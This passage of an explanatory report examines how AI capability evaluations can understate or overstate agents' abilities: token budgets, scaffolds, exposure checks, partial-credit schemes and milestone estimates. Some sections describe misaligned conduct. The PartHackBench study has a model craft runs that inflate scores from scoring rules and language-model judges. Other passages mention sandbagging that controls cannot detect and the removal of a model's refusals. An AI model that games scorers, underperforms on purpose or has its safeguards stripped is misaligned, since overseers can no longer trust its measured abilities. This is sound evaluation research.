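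A fixed token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, and billions for a week. In AISI's tests, no model completed the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. An evaluator who used the smaller budget would have concluded that these models were far from able to do a day-long cyber task.

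In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), by AISI and Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The larger budget is affordable, since a run with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

A larger token budget does not always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. Going from the usual budget to the largest one raised the average score by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The gain was 0.3 points on a test of medical conversations and another of software engineering.

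Hitting the limit also doesn't prove that the budget was too small. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag problems. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, perhaps because the model was verbose. However, doubling is a small change compared with those in AISI's tests, in which recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

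### How much can a better set-up change a score?

Changing the scaffold can take a model from failing almost every task to completing most of them. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks in simulated workspaces, six models completed between 0 and 8% of the tasks with a bare set-up. Between 39% and 65% of these runs ended within three steps, because the agents did not know what they could do in the workspace. With added instructions and descriptions of how to work there, the best model completed 63%. The paper attributes the low scores to a lack of information rather than a lack of capability.

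Gains are smaller when the original scaffold is already reasonable. AISI spent two weeks improving a cyber agent's system prompt, tools and structure, and the agent's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the unoptimised one needed. A better scaffold can therefore have the same effect as a larger token budget.

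Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent without expert knowledge or help from a stronger model. They began with a freely available coding model that solved 58% of the InterCode problems in their test set on a single attempt. They tried five changes:

- repeating attempts
- allowing more turns per attempt
- having the model revise its prompt after each failure
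- training it on its own successes
- having it redesign its own workflow

Less than $36 of computing raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to its original value, to above 81%. Part of this gain comes from counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. But revising the prompt worked better than repeating the attempt, and training on only 33 successful runs also helped on problems the model had not seen.

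Elicitation hardly reduces other failures. The same OpenAI team that removed gpt-oss's refusals in biology also trained it on 264 capture-the-flag problems. Its score on the professional-level problems rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Three further methods, including more training on successful examples and choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, added at most four percentage points. On simulated networks, gpt-oss and OpenAI's stronger o3 model both scored zero unless given hints. Unlike in biology, there were no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks.

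Wallace and colleagues call poor performance in these environments "a strong indicator that a model is missing key skills" that autonomous attacks require. The small effect of so much effort supports this claim but does not identify the missing skills. Most of the failures they observed were not specific to cybersecurity. The model misjudged how long its tools could run, made errors in calling them, and abandoned promising approaches too early. A better scaffold might correct some of these habits, and the team acknowledges that its scaffolds were simple. The zero score is therefore better evidence that this agent could not complete the simulated attacks than that the underlying model lacked any particular cyber skill.

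### Runs that never reach the skill

If an agent cannot get past a website's sign-up page, its failure is not evidence about whether it can rent a server. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines *exposure* as reaching the point in a run where the agent can first use the skill being tested, and shows how much exposure can change how a score should be interpreted.

The main task tests whether an agent can remember and reuse a piece of information. The agent explores a small simulated network, finds a value that the environment generates for that run, performs 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then uses the value to obtain the final result. Exposure occurs when the value appears in something the agent has received, such as the output of a command, and not when the agent merely looks for it.

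Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value it needed to reuse in only 6 of 15 runs, and 5 of those 6 runs succeeded. Nine of its ten failures happened before it had anything to reuse, so its 5 successes in 15 runs don't show that it was bad at reusing information. Only six runs tested reuse, and five successes in six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to more than 99%. The same correction applies when every run fails. If ten runs fail and only three of them reached the step that needs the skill, the upper limit on the skill's success rate is 63% instead of 26%.

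Judging from the transcripts, the agent may have failed early on because it kept trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have been exploring the network's web services. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues ran the task in sets of three runs that shared the same generated environment. In one run, the agent received a *rescue* message after its second completed command, explaining which services used the web protocol and which used the remote-login protocol. The message did not reveal the value or where to find it. In another run, the agent received a *placebo* message of the same length at the same point, with no useful information. In the third, it received no message. Comparing rescue with placebo separates the effect of the information from the effect of being interrupted.

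They planned 92 such sets, each with eight intermediate actions. Software errors in the test system cut short five of the placebo runs, which left 87 pairs to compare. They then repeated the study with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash and changed nothing else.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 87 | 91 |
| Found the value after the rescue message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
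| Found the value after the placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Pairs in which only the rescue run found it | 29 | 1 |
| Pairs in which only the placebo run found it | 3 | 19 |
| Completed the task after the rescue message | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task after the placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task once they had found the value (all runs) | 97.6% (205 of 210) | 36.1% (90 of 249) |

The explanation holds for the older model. If the rescue message had made no difference, each of the 32 pairs with different outcomes would have been equally likely to favour either message, and a split as uneven as 29 to 3 would occur about three times in a million. Once the model had found the value, it almost always finished the task. It scored low in the first 15 runs because it failed to find the value, and anyone who took that score as evidence of poor memory would have badly underestimated the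 model.

The same message made the newer model less likely to find the value. This model hardly needed help finding it, since it did so in 90 of 91 placebo runs, but it then failed in nearly two-thirds of the runs where it had found the value. The lower completion rate after the rescue message could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but the drop in how often the model found the value is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00004). A diagnosis made on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even when the task and the scaffold are identical.

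The newer model's failures also show the limits of exposure as a check. After finding the value, the agent must complete the intermediate actions before it can use it, and it may fail at those even if it remembers the value. Shao and colleagues do not settle what caused the failures. One possible cause is their limit of 1,024 output tokens per response, which they kept from the study of the older model.

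Their other tasks can mislead in similar ways. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a secret and use it later, and it succeeded in four of five short versions but only two of five long ones. The three failures came from a second search that only the long version required, not from forgetting. The model found the secret in all five long versions and used it correctly whenever it completed the second search. Another task was meant to compare how agents respond when the same action gives an ambiguous result twice. In 20 runs, no agent saw the second result because they all changed approach after the first or stopped earlier, so there was no data for the comparison.

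The same problem affected a government test of a leading model. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version may have gained industrial skills, but the April failure gave no grounds for saying that the earlier version lacked them.

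### Checks that make a failure informative

To find out whether a failure reflects a missing skill, evaluators can show that the runs reached the point where the skill was needed, show that the test can be passed, and increase their effort until the score stops rising.

To show that a test gave the agent a chance to use the skill, evaluators have to decide beforehand which observable event marks the point where the skill is needed, and then report how many runs reached it. If few did, they can start the agent from a prepared state at that point.

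To show that the test is passable, a person or model known to have the skill should take it. A human pass shows that the task can be solved, but humans usually work without the agent's scaffold, prompt or token limit, so their results cannot reveal faults in those. A model that passes under identical conditions is a better control. In the study by Shao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all 15 of its runs with the same scaffold and limits as Flash, which rules out a broken task or an unusable scaffold as the cause of Flash's failures. For the most dangerous skills there may be no such model, and human results can be scarce too. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks, and has few timings for the longest ones. A control also cannot detect refusal or deliberate underperformance, because these depend on the model being tested.

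The third check is whether the score has stopped rising. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and turns until it does, and publishing the evidence. McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to measure this. They compare the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

gain = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

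They count a gain of less than one percentage point as a plateau, which is a strict standard. A score that rises from 40% to 41% over the last doubling of the token budget is still gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase. On AISI's capture-the-flag problems, all ten models they examined were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. Even a real plateau applies only to the kind of effort that evaluators increased, because a limit on turns or a poor scaffold can also flatten the curve.

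The check is weakest when a model has never succeeded, which is also when it matters most for an inability argument. A success rate of zero is flat from the start, so it cannot show whether more effort would help. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack at any budget up to 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have seen a plateau. Evaluators need a score that can rise before the first success, such as the number of milestones the agent reaches.

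## What does partial credit measure?

Partial credit is a score for the progress an agent makes in a run, whether or not it finishes the task. It distinguishes between failed runs that would all get zero under pass-or-fail scoring. But progress can mean several things, and the score depends heavily on which meaning evaluators choose.

### One run, nine scores

Suppose the server agent earns enough money for a month's rent and keeps a record of its payments, but cannot get through the hosting company's sign-up page. It asks for help on a forum, and a stranger lends it a server. The agent installs the program and sets it to restart after a crash. After twelve days the stranger takes the server back, so at the end of the month the agent still has its money but no server.

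The evaluators had expected five milestones, in this order:

1. The agent has earned a month's rent.
2. It has an account with a hosting company.
3. A server accepts its login.
4. The program runs on the server.
5. The program has run for thirty days without interruption.

The agent reached milestones 1, 3 and 4. The simplest score is the number of milestones reached divided by five, but this gives opening an account as much credit as thirty days of service. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for agents on long tasks, avoids this by weighting each subtask by how critical it is and adding up the weights of the completed ones. Suppose the evaluators give 20% to earning the money, 5% each to the account and the login, 10% to running the program and 60% to the thirty days of service.

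Evaluators can also record only the furthest milestone. That works if nobody can reach a late milestone without passing the earlier ones, but here the agent reached a later milestone without opening an account. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, applies the opposite rule and counts a requirement as failed if its prerequisite failed. Under that rule, if each of the five milestones is a prerequisite of the next, the agent gets credit only for the money.

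A rubric is a list of written requirements that a person, a program or another model marks one by one. Suppose a rubric for the server task has eight requirements in three groups:

- Money: the agent earned a month's rent and kept a record of its payments.
- Server: it has a hosting account, a working login and a month paid in advance.
- Service: the program runs, restarts after a crash and lasts thirty days.

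The agent met both requirements in the money group, one of three in the server group and two of three in the service group. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) turns such marks into a score in three ways: the share of all requirements met, the average of the groups' separate shares, and the share of groups completed in full.

Under the last scheme, evaluators inspect only the run's final state. On day thirty, they check whether the agent still has the money it earned, whether a server accepts its login, whether the program is running, and whether its log covers all thirty days without a gap. The agent passes only the money check.

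| Scheme | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion only | Not finished | 0% |
| Milestones with prerequisites | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Final state | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Rubric, groups completed in full | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Weighted milestones | 20% + 5% + 10% | 35% |
| Milestones counted | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Rubric, all requirements | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Rubric, average of groups | (1 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 | 67% |
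| Furthest milestone | 4th of 5 | 80% |

Some rubrics also contain mandatory requirements, and failing one sets the whole score to zero. If the hosting account were mandatory, the agent's 63% would become 0%. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing presentations, rejects an earlier benchmark's rule of this kind because it would give zero to an attempt that made meaningful progress. Its own rule still treats some checks as critical but awards proportional credit.

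The choice of scheme matters as much in practice. Gill and colleagues gave agents 110 office tasks that each required live web research and ended in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet, finished 2.7% of the tasks. It fully completed 35.4% of the groups of requirements, met 64.7% of the individual requirements, and averaged 70.0% across the groups. One of its slide decks scored 14%, 59% and 54% on these three partial measures, and was too badly laid out to use.

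### What happens when a model takes an unplanned route

A list of milestones usually describes the route its writer had in mind. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a set of ten capture-the-flag challenges in which an agent has to take full control of a target machine. The checkpoints for each challenge come from a solution published online and follow its order. The score is the number of checkpoints completed. The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% on average, and the next best 22%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag in any challenge.

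The checkpoints are results, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine, so an agent that reaches the same result with a different tool still gets the credit. But an agent that takes a different path loses credit for any checkpoints it skips. If it gained full control but skipped three of eight checkpoints, it would score 63% despite solving the challenge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a published solution may describe only one of several paths, and they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each. They saw no such case in the runs they checked by hand, and they describe each of their challenges as having a single solution path.

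*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) scores the computer's final state instead. It has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread over several applications, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The evaluators check them all against the final state, in no fixed order, so an agent can score equally well by different routes, such as editing a file directly or clicking through the menus.

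This design has its own weakness, because an agent can produce the state that the evaluators check without doing what the user asked. The benchmark's developers give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the evaluator checks only the places along the way, a driving route also earns credit. The developers search for such loopholes by hand, with tests written by coding agents, and by reading transcripts of trial runs. They also look for rigid checks that mark down correct solutions, for instance over harmless formatting differences.

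*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live software services, falls between these designs. It defines many of its checkpoints by an effect and accepts any tool on a list of those that can produce it. But only 15.5% of these 4,651 checkpoints list more than one tool, so at the rest an agent must call the one listed tool to pass. All the published results come from runs without an optional second stage, in which a language model can accept a tool that is not on the list.

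Suppose the task allows borrowing and the stranger had left the server with our agent for the whole month. The agent would have completed the task, but it would score 100% on the final state, 80% on a count of the five milestones, and 20% if each milestone were a prerequisite for the next. The low scores are the dangerous error for an inability argument. A list based on one path understates what an agent with a workaround can do, so evaluators may conclude that the agent is far from completing a task it has already completed. A loose check of the final state makes a weak agent look capable, which may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards. Evaluators who use a fixed list should therefore record full completion separately, using a test that does not depend on the list.

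### More progress, fewer finished tasks

One model can make more progress on average than another but fully complete tasks less often. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In half of the tasks the agent receives a single assignment, and in the other half it also deals with a simulated employee who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. Each attempt gets a reward between 0 and 1 for the requirements it meets, where 1 is a full pass, but failing a mandatory requirement sets the reward to 0.

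On the 25 single-assignment tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the higher mean reward and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had more full passes.

| 200 attempts per model | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward (95% interval) | 0.513 (0.363 to 0.662) | 0.438 (0.282 to 0.596) |
| Full passes (95% interval) | 38.5% (25.5% to 52.0%) | 42.0% (26.5% to 58.0%) |
| Attempts with zero reward | 95 | 112 |
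| Attempts with partial reward | 28 | 4 |
| Attempts with full reward | 77 | 84 |

The reversal comes entirely from the attempts in the partial row. Gemini's total reward was 0.513 × 200, or about 102.6. Full passes account for 77 of this, which leaves 25.6 for the 28 partial attempts, about 0.91 each. Opus's four partial attempts earned about 0.9 each, but there were too few of them to make up the difference. If a partial attempt is worth *v* on average, Gemini leads when

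77 + 28*v* > 84 + 4*v*, that is, when *v* > 0.29.

Gemini's record on these tasks is therefore better than Opus's only for someone who values a near miss at more than 29% of a finished job.

These results do not show that either model is better at banking. The intervals overlap widely, and Rupawalla found no supported difference between the two models on either measure after correcting for the number of comparisons. The reversal is absent from the tasks with a simulated employee, where Opus led on both mean reward (0.538 to 0.510) and full passes (44.0% to 36.5%). But when Opus marked those attempts instead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini led on mean reward by 0.005, while Opus still had the most full passes.

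Average partial credit and full-pass counts differ more on individual tasks. On a task about seasonal funding, Gemini averaged 0.922 but never fully passed, while Opus averaged 0.856 and passed four of eight attempts. On another task, Gemini averaged 0.500 and passed four of eight. On a third, about financing equipment, it averaged 0.939 but fully passed only one of eight attempts. In the other seven, it replaced a note in the file and lost a statement from the earlier note.

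Whether such a fault matters depends on the task. A bank may need the note, but an attacker who forgets to keep records has still carried out the attack. A rubric that demands every item can understate a dangerous ability, while an average over items can overstate it. Before evaluators treat a near miss as a failure, they should check that the harm could not have happened without the missing item.

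*OSWORLD 2.0* contains a similar reversal. When Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed several actions per step, its partial score was 48.9%, slightly below the 49.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The gap between partial scores and completion also widens as tasks get longer. None of the models compared completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores on those tasks remained high.

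### Progress that an agent later undoes

Our server agent scored 80% on its furthest milestone and 25% on the final state, mainly because it lost the server. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) measured how much an agent can gain from this difference. They paired honest and manipulative runs with equal progress, because otherwise the manipulative run might have made more real progress.

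Each of their 18 test tasks has three to five conditions that should hold at the end, such as a record having a certain value. An honest run performs part of the task and stops. A language model then gets three attempts to write a second run that earns a higher score from a named scoring rule. A separate program replays both runs, and the scoring rule has no access to its verdicts. The program accepts the pair only if the same conditions, not just the same number of them, hold at the end of both runs, and if the agent, rather than somebody else, brought about the same ones in each. The researchers compare scores only for accepted pairs.

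In one of their illustrations, two runs both end with two of three conditions met, but the second run had briefly met all three before reversing one. A rule that scores each run by the highest point it reached gives the second run 1 and the first, honest run 2/3.

The model produced an acceptable pair for 15 of the 18 tasks. Under the highest-point rule, the second run scored 0.252 more than the honest one on average (95% interval 0.154 to 0.351). Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it gained more than 0.10, and 10 of the 15 did. They also took the honest runs of 14 tasks and, in each, undid a condition that already held. The highest-point rule detected none of these rollbacks, and could not have, because a maximum never falls.

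A rule that scores only the final state showed no inflation and detected all 14 rollbacks, but this too follows from the rule's definition, since the researchers matched the pairs on their final states. The results for two language-model judges are more informative. The judges gave the same manipulative runs 0.022 and 0.017 too much on average, and detected 10 and 12 of the 14 rollbacks. When the attacking model targeted each judge directly, inflation rose to 0.069 and 0.048. The attacks were deliberate and the environment was small and artificial, so these figures do not indicate how often agents inflate their scores unprompted.

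When evaluators measure a dangerous ability, the highest point an agent reached is sometimes a better score than the final state. An agent that met a condition and then undid it has still shown that it can meet it. Our server agent can evidently install the program, although no trace of the installation remains. Some harms are also irreversible, and an agent that held stolen data for a minute may already have passed it on. The final state is the better score for judging what the agent accomplished, while the highest point is better for judging what it can do, provided that the evaluators confirm that each milestone was genuine when the agent reached it. The highest point does not show that the agent can hold all its gains at once, which many whole tasks require.

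### Why a score of 70% is not a 70% chance of success

An agent that averages 70% on a task with ten equally weighted milestones may have completed the task in 70% of its runs or in none of them. It could have finished seven runs in ten and reached no milestones in the other three, or it could have stopped after the seventh milestone every time.

*Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, explains in an appendix how much can be inferred from an average score. A robot has to move four objects. It gets up to one point for each object and a fifth point for completing the whole job, and the total is divided by five. An incomplete run can therefore score at most 4/5. A robot that lifts all four objects but fails to put any of them down correctly still scores 0.64.

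The argument works for any scheme in which a completed run scores 1 and an incomplete one scores between 0 and some maximum *m*. If a fraction *p* of the runs are complete, the average score *S* is at least *p* and at most *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*. Rearranging gives

(*S* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) ≤ *p* ≤ *S*,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. In the robot's case, an average of 0.9 means that between 50% and 90% of the runs were complete. An average of 0.7 means anything from none to 70%. With ten equal milestones *m* is 0.9, so any average up to 90% is compatible with no completed run at all.

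The average score is thus at best an upper bound on the completion rate in the observed runs. It can fall below that rate if the scoring scheme gives completed runs less than full credit for taking an unplanned route. For example, an agent that always finishes by a shortcut worth 63% has an average score of 63% and a completion rate of 100%.

Partial scores also distinguish successful runs from failed ones only moderately well. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had a language model mark runs against a checklist, using only the record of each run, and compared the marks with the official test of the result. A randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failing one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the record supported all nine checklist items, but the official test rejected the file the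 agent had saved. Marking errors, rather than partial credit itself, may explain some of this weakness.

A score of 70% also does not mean that the agent has overcome 70% of the difficulty. The best run in AISI's comparison of seven models on its simulated corporate network completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but an expert would have needed only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours, or 43%, to complete those steps. Weighting steps by human time would correct for this, but human time is a poor guide to what is hard for models. *OSWORLD 2.0* notes that tasks which are easy for people often remain hard for agents.

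### Low scores with a single cause

A low score can come from one early obstacle that keeps the agent from attempting the later steps. If those steps require an account, an agent that fails at the sign-up page scores 20% on the five milestones, however good it is at the rest.

The same thing can happen to an average over many tasks. In the tests by Gill and colleagues, Comet passed 60.8% of the checks on document structure, its lowest rate for any of the main methods of checking. But 84 of the 124 failures came from a single task, in which it built a slide deck without the structure the user asked for. Without those failures, the rate would be about 83%. Someone who read only the average might conclude that Comet was generally poor at structure.

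An agent can also score above zero without making progress, because some requirements forbid an action and doing nothing meets them. Rupawalla calculated what an idle agent would score on each of the 50 banking tasks. On 45 of them, it would fail a mandatory requirement and get zero. On the other five, its maximum score would range from 0.67 to 0.90, if the judge accepted everything else. Evaluators need this baseline to tell whether a score reflects more than inaction.

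Marking errors can also raise or lower a score. DeepRed uses one language model to summarise each run and another to decide which checkpoints the agent reached. The best pair agreed with human markers almost as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But with one of the three summarising models, agreement fell below chance whichever model judged the run, presumably because the summaries omitted or distorted the evidence.

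### Diagnosis and trends

Partial credit is most useful for showing where agents fail. Rupawalla marked the agent's main decision separately from the actions that should follow. The decision was acceptable in 574 of the 800 attempts at single-assignment tasks, but in 173 of those 574 the agent did not complete the required actions. Better financial reasoning would not have helped in these cases. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that their agents made most of their progress in the first twenty steps, then tended to get lost, repeat failing commands or start again. They attribute this to poor planning, not ignorance of the security tools.

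Partial credit can also detect the effect of a change that does not alter the pass rate. Qin and colleagues compared 1,946 pairs of runs, in which one run had written instructions for that type of task and the other did not. Among the 879 pairs where the instructions did not change whether the agent passed, the partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. An evaluator who looked only at passes would have missed these changes and could not have investigated why the instructions helped some runs and harmed others.

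Partial credit can show a trend before any model succeeds, as long as the tasks and the scoring stay the same. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotics benchmark, notes that its partial-credit rules differ between tasks, so scores can be compared across systems only on the same task. A rise from 20% to 40% on one test cannot be compared with the same rise on another.

Partial scores may also follow a different trend from completion rates. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was only about five points higher, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Strong models pass the easier checkpoints with relatively few tokens but differ in how often they finish. A forecaster who tracked only partial scores would have seen progress level off while the completion rate rose by more than half.

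An average score is not detailed enough to support an argument that an agent is unable to do a task. Two agents could each attempt a task with ten milestones ten times and reach nine milestones in every run, so that both score 90% and neither ever finishes. The first might miss the same milestone every time, while the second misses a different one in each run. The first may lack a skill, and if that skill is necessary, more attempts will not help. The second has reached every milestone in nine of its ten runs, and unless something forces it to miss one in every run, it will probably finish if it keeps trying. To distinguish such agents, evaluators have to publish which milestones each run reached, along with the number of runs that completed the task.

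## Can results on the parts give a probability for the whole?

Evaluators who know how often an agent passes each milestone can try to estimate how often it would complete the whole task, most obviously by multiplying the rates. This is sometimes correct, but when researchers have compared the product with real end-to-end runs, it has usually been too low. That error is dangerous in an inability argument because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

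### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 to estimate success rates that are too low to observe directly. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They give the agent a prepared start before each milestone, record how often it succeeds from there, and multiply the results:

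P(whole task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁).

Here P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the probability that the agent reaches the second milestone, given that it has reached the first.

The prepared start can come from a person or from the agent. The DeepMind team used a human-written solution to the earlier milestones, while Højmark and colleagues picked one of the agent's successful runs at random and continued from where it had stopped. For the server agent, a human-written start might be an account that a staff member had funded. A start from the agent's own run would be the account it had funded itself, along with its notes and any problems it had created along the way.

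Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance at each. Its chance of completing the task is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. If evaluators make 100 end-to-end runs, there is a 78% chance that none will succeed. About 95 of those runs will stop at the first milestone and provide no evidence about the second. With the milestone method, evaluators make 100 attempts at each milestone. This takes roughly the same amount of work, since each attempt covers only part of the task, and there is only about a 1% chance that at least one milestone will have no successes.

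The gain in precision is easy to calculate. The variance of an estimate measures how widely it would scatter if the evaluators repeated the whole exercise. For the success rate in 100 end-to-end runs, it is

0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100 ≈ 0.0000249.

For the product of two separately estimated rates, it is

(0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100)² − 0.0025² ≈ 0.0000026,

which is about nine and a half times smaller. Evaluators would need nearly a thousand end-to-end runs to match it. The estimate is still rough, with a typical error of 0.16 percentage points on a true value of 0.25%. Højmark and colleagues show that splitting a task in this way never increases the variance, provided that the task really is a sequence of necessary milestones.

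Some tasks fit this description closely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) concerns the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A million-step run is expensive, so the researchers first estimated the success rate of a single step from a random sample of steps. Every agent had the same strategy in its prompt, so each step had one correct answer and the researchers could calculate its starting position. The error rate also changed little as they added disks. A dangerous task, by contrast, seldom has a single correct next move, and nobody can calculate in advance what situation the agent will face at step 40.

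### Charging for an expert's help

If an agent fails every attempt at one milestone, the product of the observed rates is zero, no matter how well it did on the others. The DeepMind team proposed a second method for these cases, *expert best-of-N*. At each step, evaluators sample *N* possible next actions from the model and rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert goes down the list and chooses the first action that would make progress. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the task is done.

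The evaluators then charge the agent for the help. Choosing the action ranked *i* costs

log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits,

and each bit halves the estimated probability of success. A step on which the expert chose rank *i* therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These fractions add up to 1 if the list is long enough, so they can serve as a prior probability for each rank. The formula follows from a result in information theory, that picking out an item with prior probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits on average. But nothing in the theory requires this particular prior, and it has little to do with how likely the model was to take a useful action by itself.

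Even accepting the model's first option counts as one bit. If a task has ten trivial steps and the expert accepts the first option at each, the estimated probability of success is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, although the model would almost always have completed the task unaided.

A different prior would reduce this error but not remove it. Højmark and colleagues argue that no general conversion from bits to probabilities can work as long as every step adds a minimum number of bits. An easy task can be lengthened with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", until it has the same bit count as a hard task. Each added step leaves the chance of success almost unchanged, so the two tasks still have very different success rates. The bit count can also be too low. If only one of 16 sampled actions would help and it is ranked first, the estimate falls by half, whereas an agent acting alone would have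 taken that action perhaps one time in 16.

### Checking the estimates against real runs

In the first test of these methods, Højmark and colleagues used ten harmless tasks with between two and eight milestones each. In one, the agent follows a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. In another, it debugs a script and uses the output in a mathematical problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 the other four. The researchers made 100 end-to-end runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method.

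Each end-to-end run received two grades. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under final-answer grading, only the final answer had to be correct. The upper limit in the table is the top of the 97.5% interval for the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Observed, strict grading | Observed, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
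|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Folder trail | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
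| Fibonacci arithmetic | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volumes | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the observed rate fell outside the interval for only one task, the program modification. That miss is weak evidence against the method because it rests on a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

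The same task does show how much a prepared start can matter. Only seven of the 100 attempts at its first milestone succeeded. Those seven produced poor work, which the attempts at the second milestone had to build on. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten observed rates were above the upper limit. Two of these misses were narrow (25% against 23.2%, and 76% against 75.3%), and 100 runs are too few to confirm differences that small. But all ten estimates were below the observed rate, some of them far below. The agent finished the folder trail 79% of the time, but the upper limit was 47.7%, so a developer relying on that limit would have wrongly concluded that the agent would finish less than half the time.

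The difference between the two gradings explains most of this. On the folder trail, 33 of the 100 runs ended in the right answer without a correct submission at every milestone. The product of the milestone rates leaves out these runs because it gives only the probability of success by the planned path. Højmark and colleagues note that agents can often complete milestones in a different order, just as people can fill in a crossword or fix the bugs in a large program in different orders.

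Agents can also skip a milestone that the final answer does not depend on. In one mathematical problem, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Agents can also guess. One subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still pass it one time in twelve. Sometimes a model guessed the output of a long program without running it. Some agents reached a milestone but forgot to submit it or used the wrong syntax, so the method recorded a failure despite their progress.

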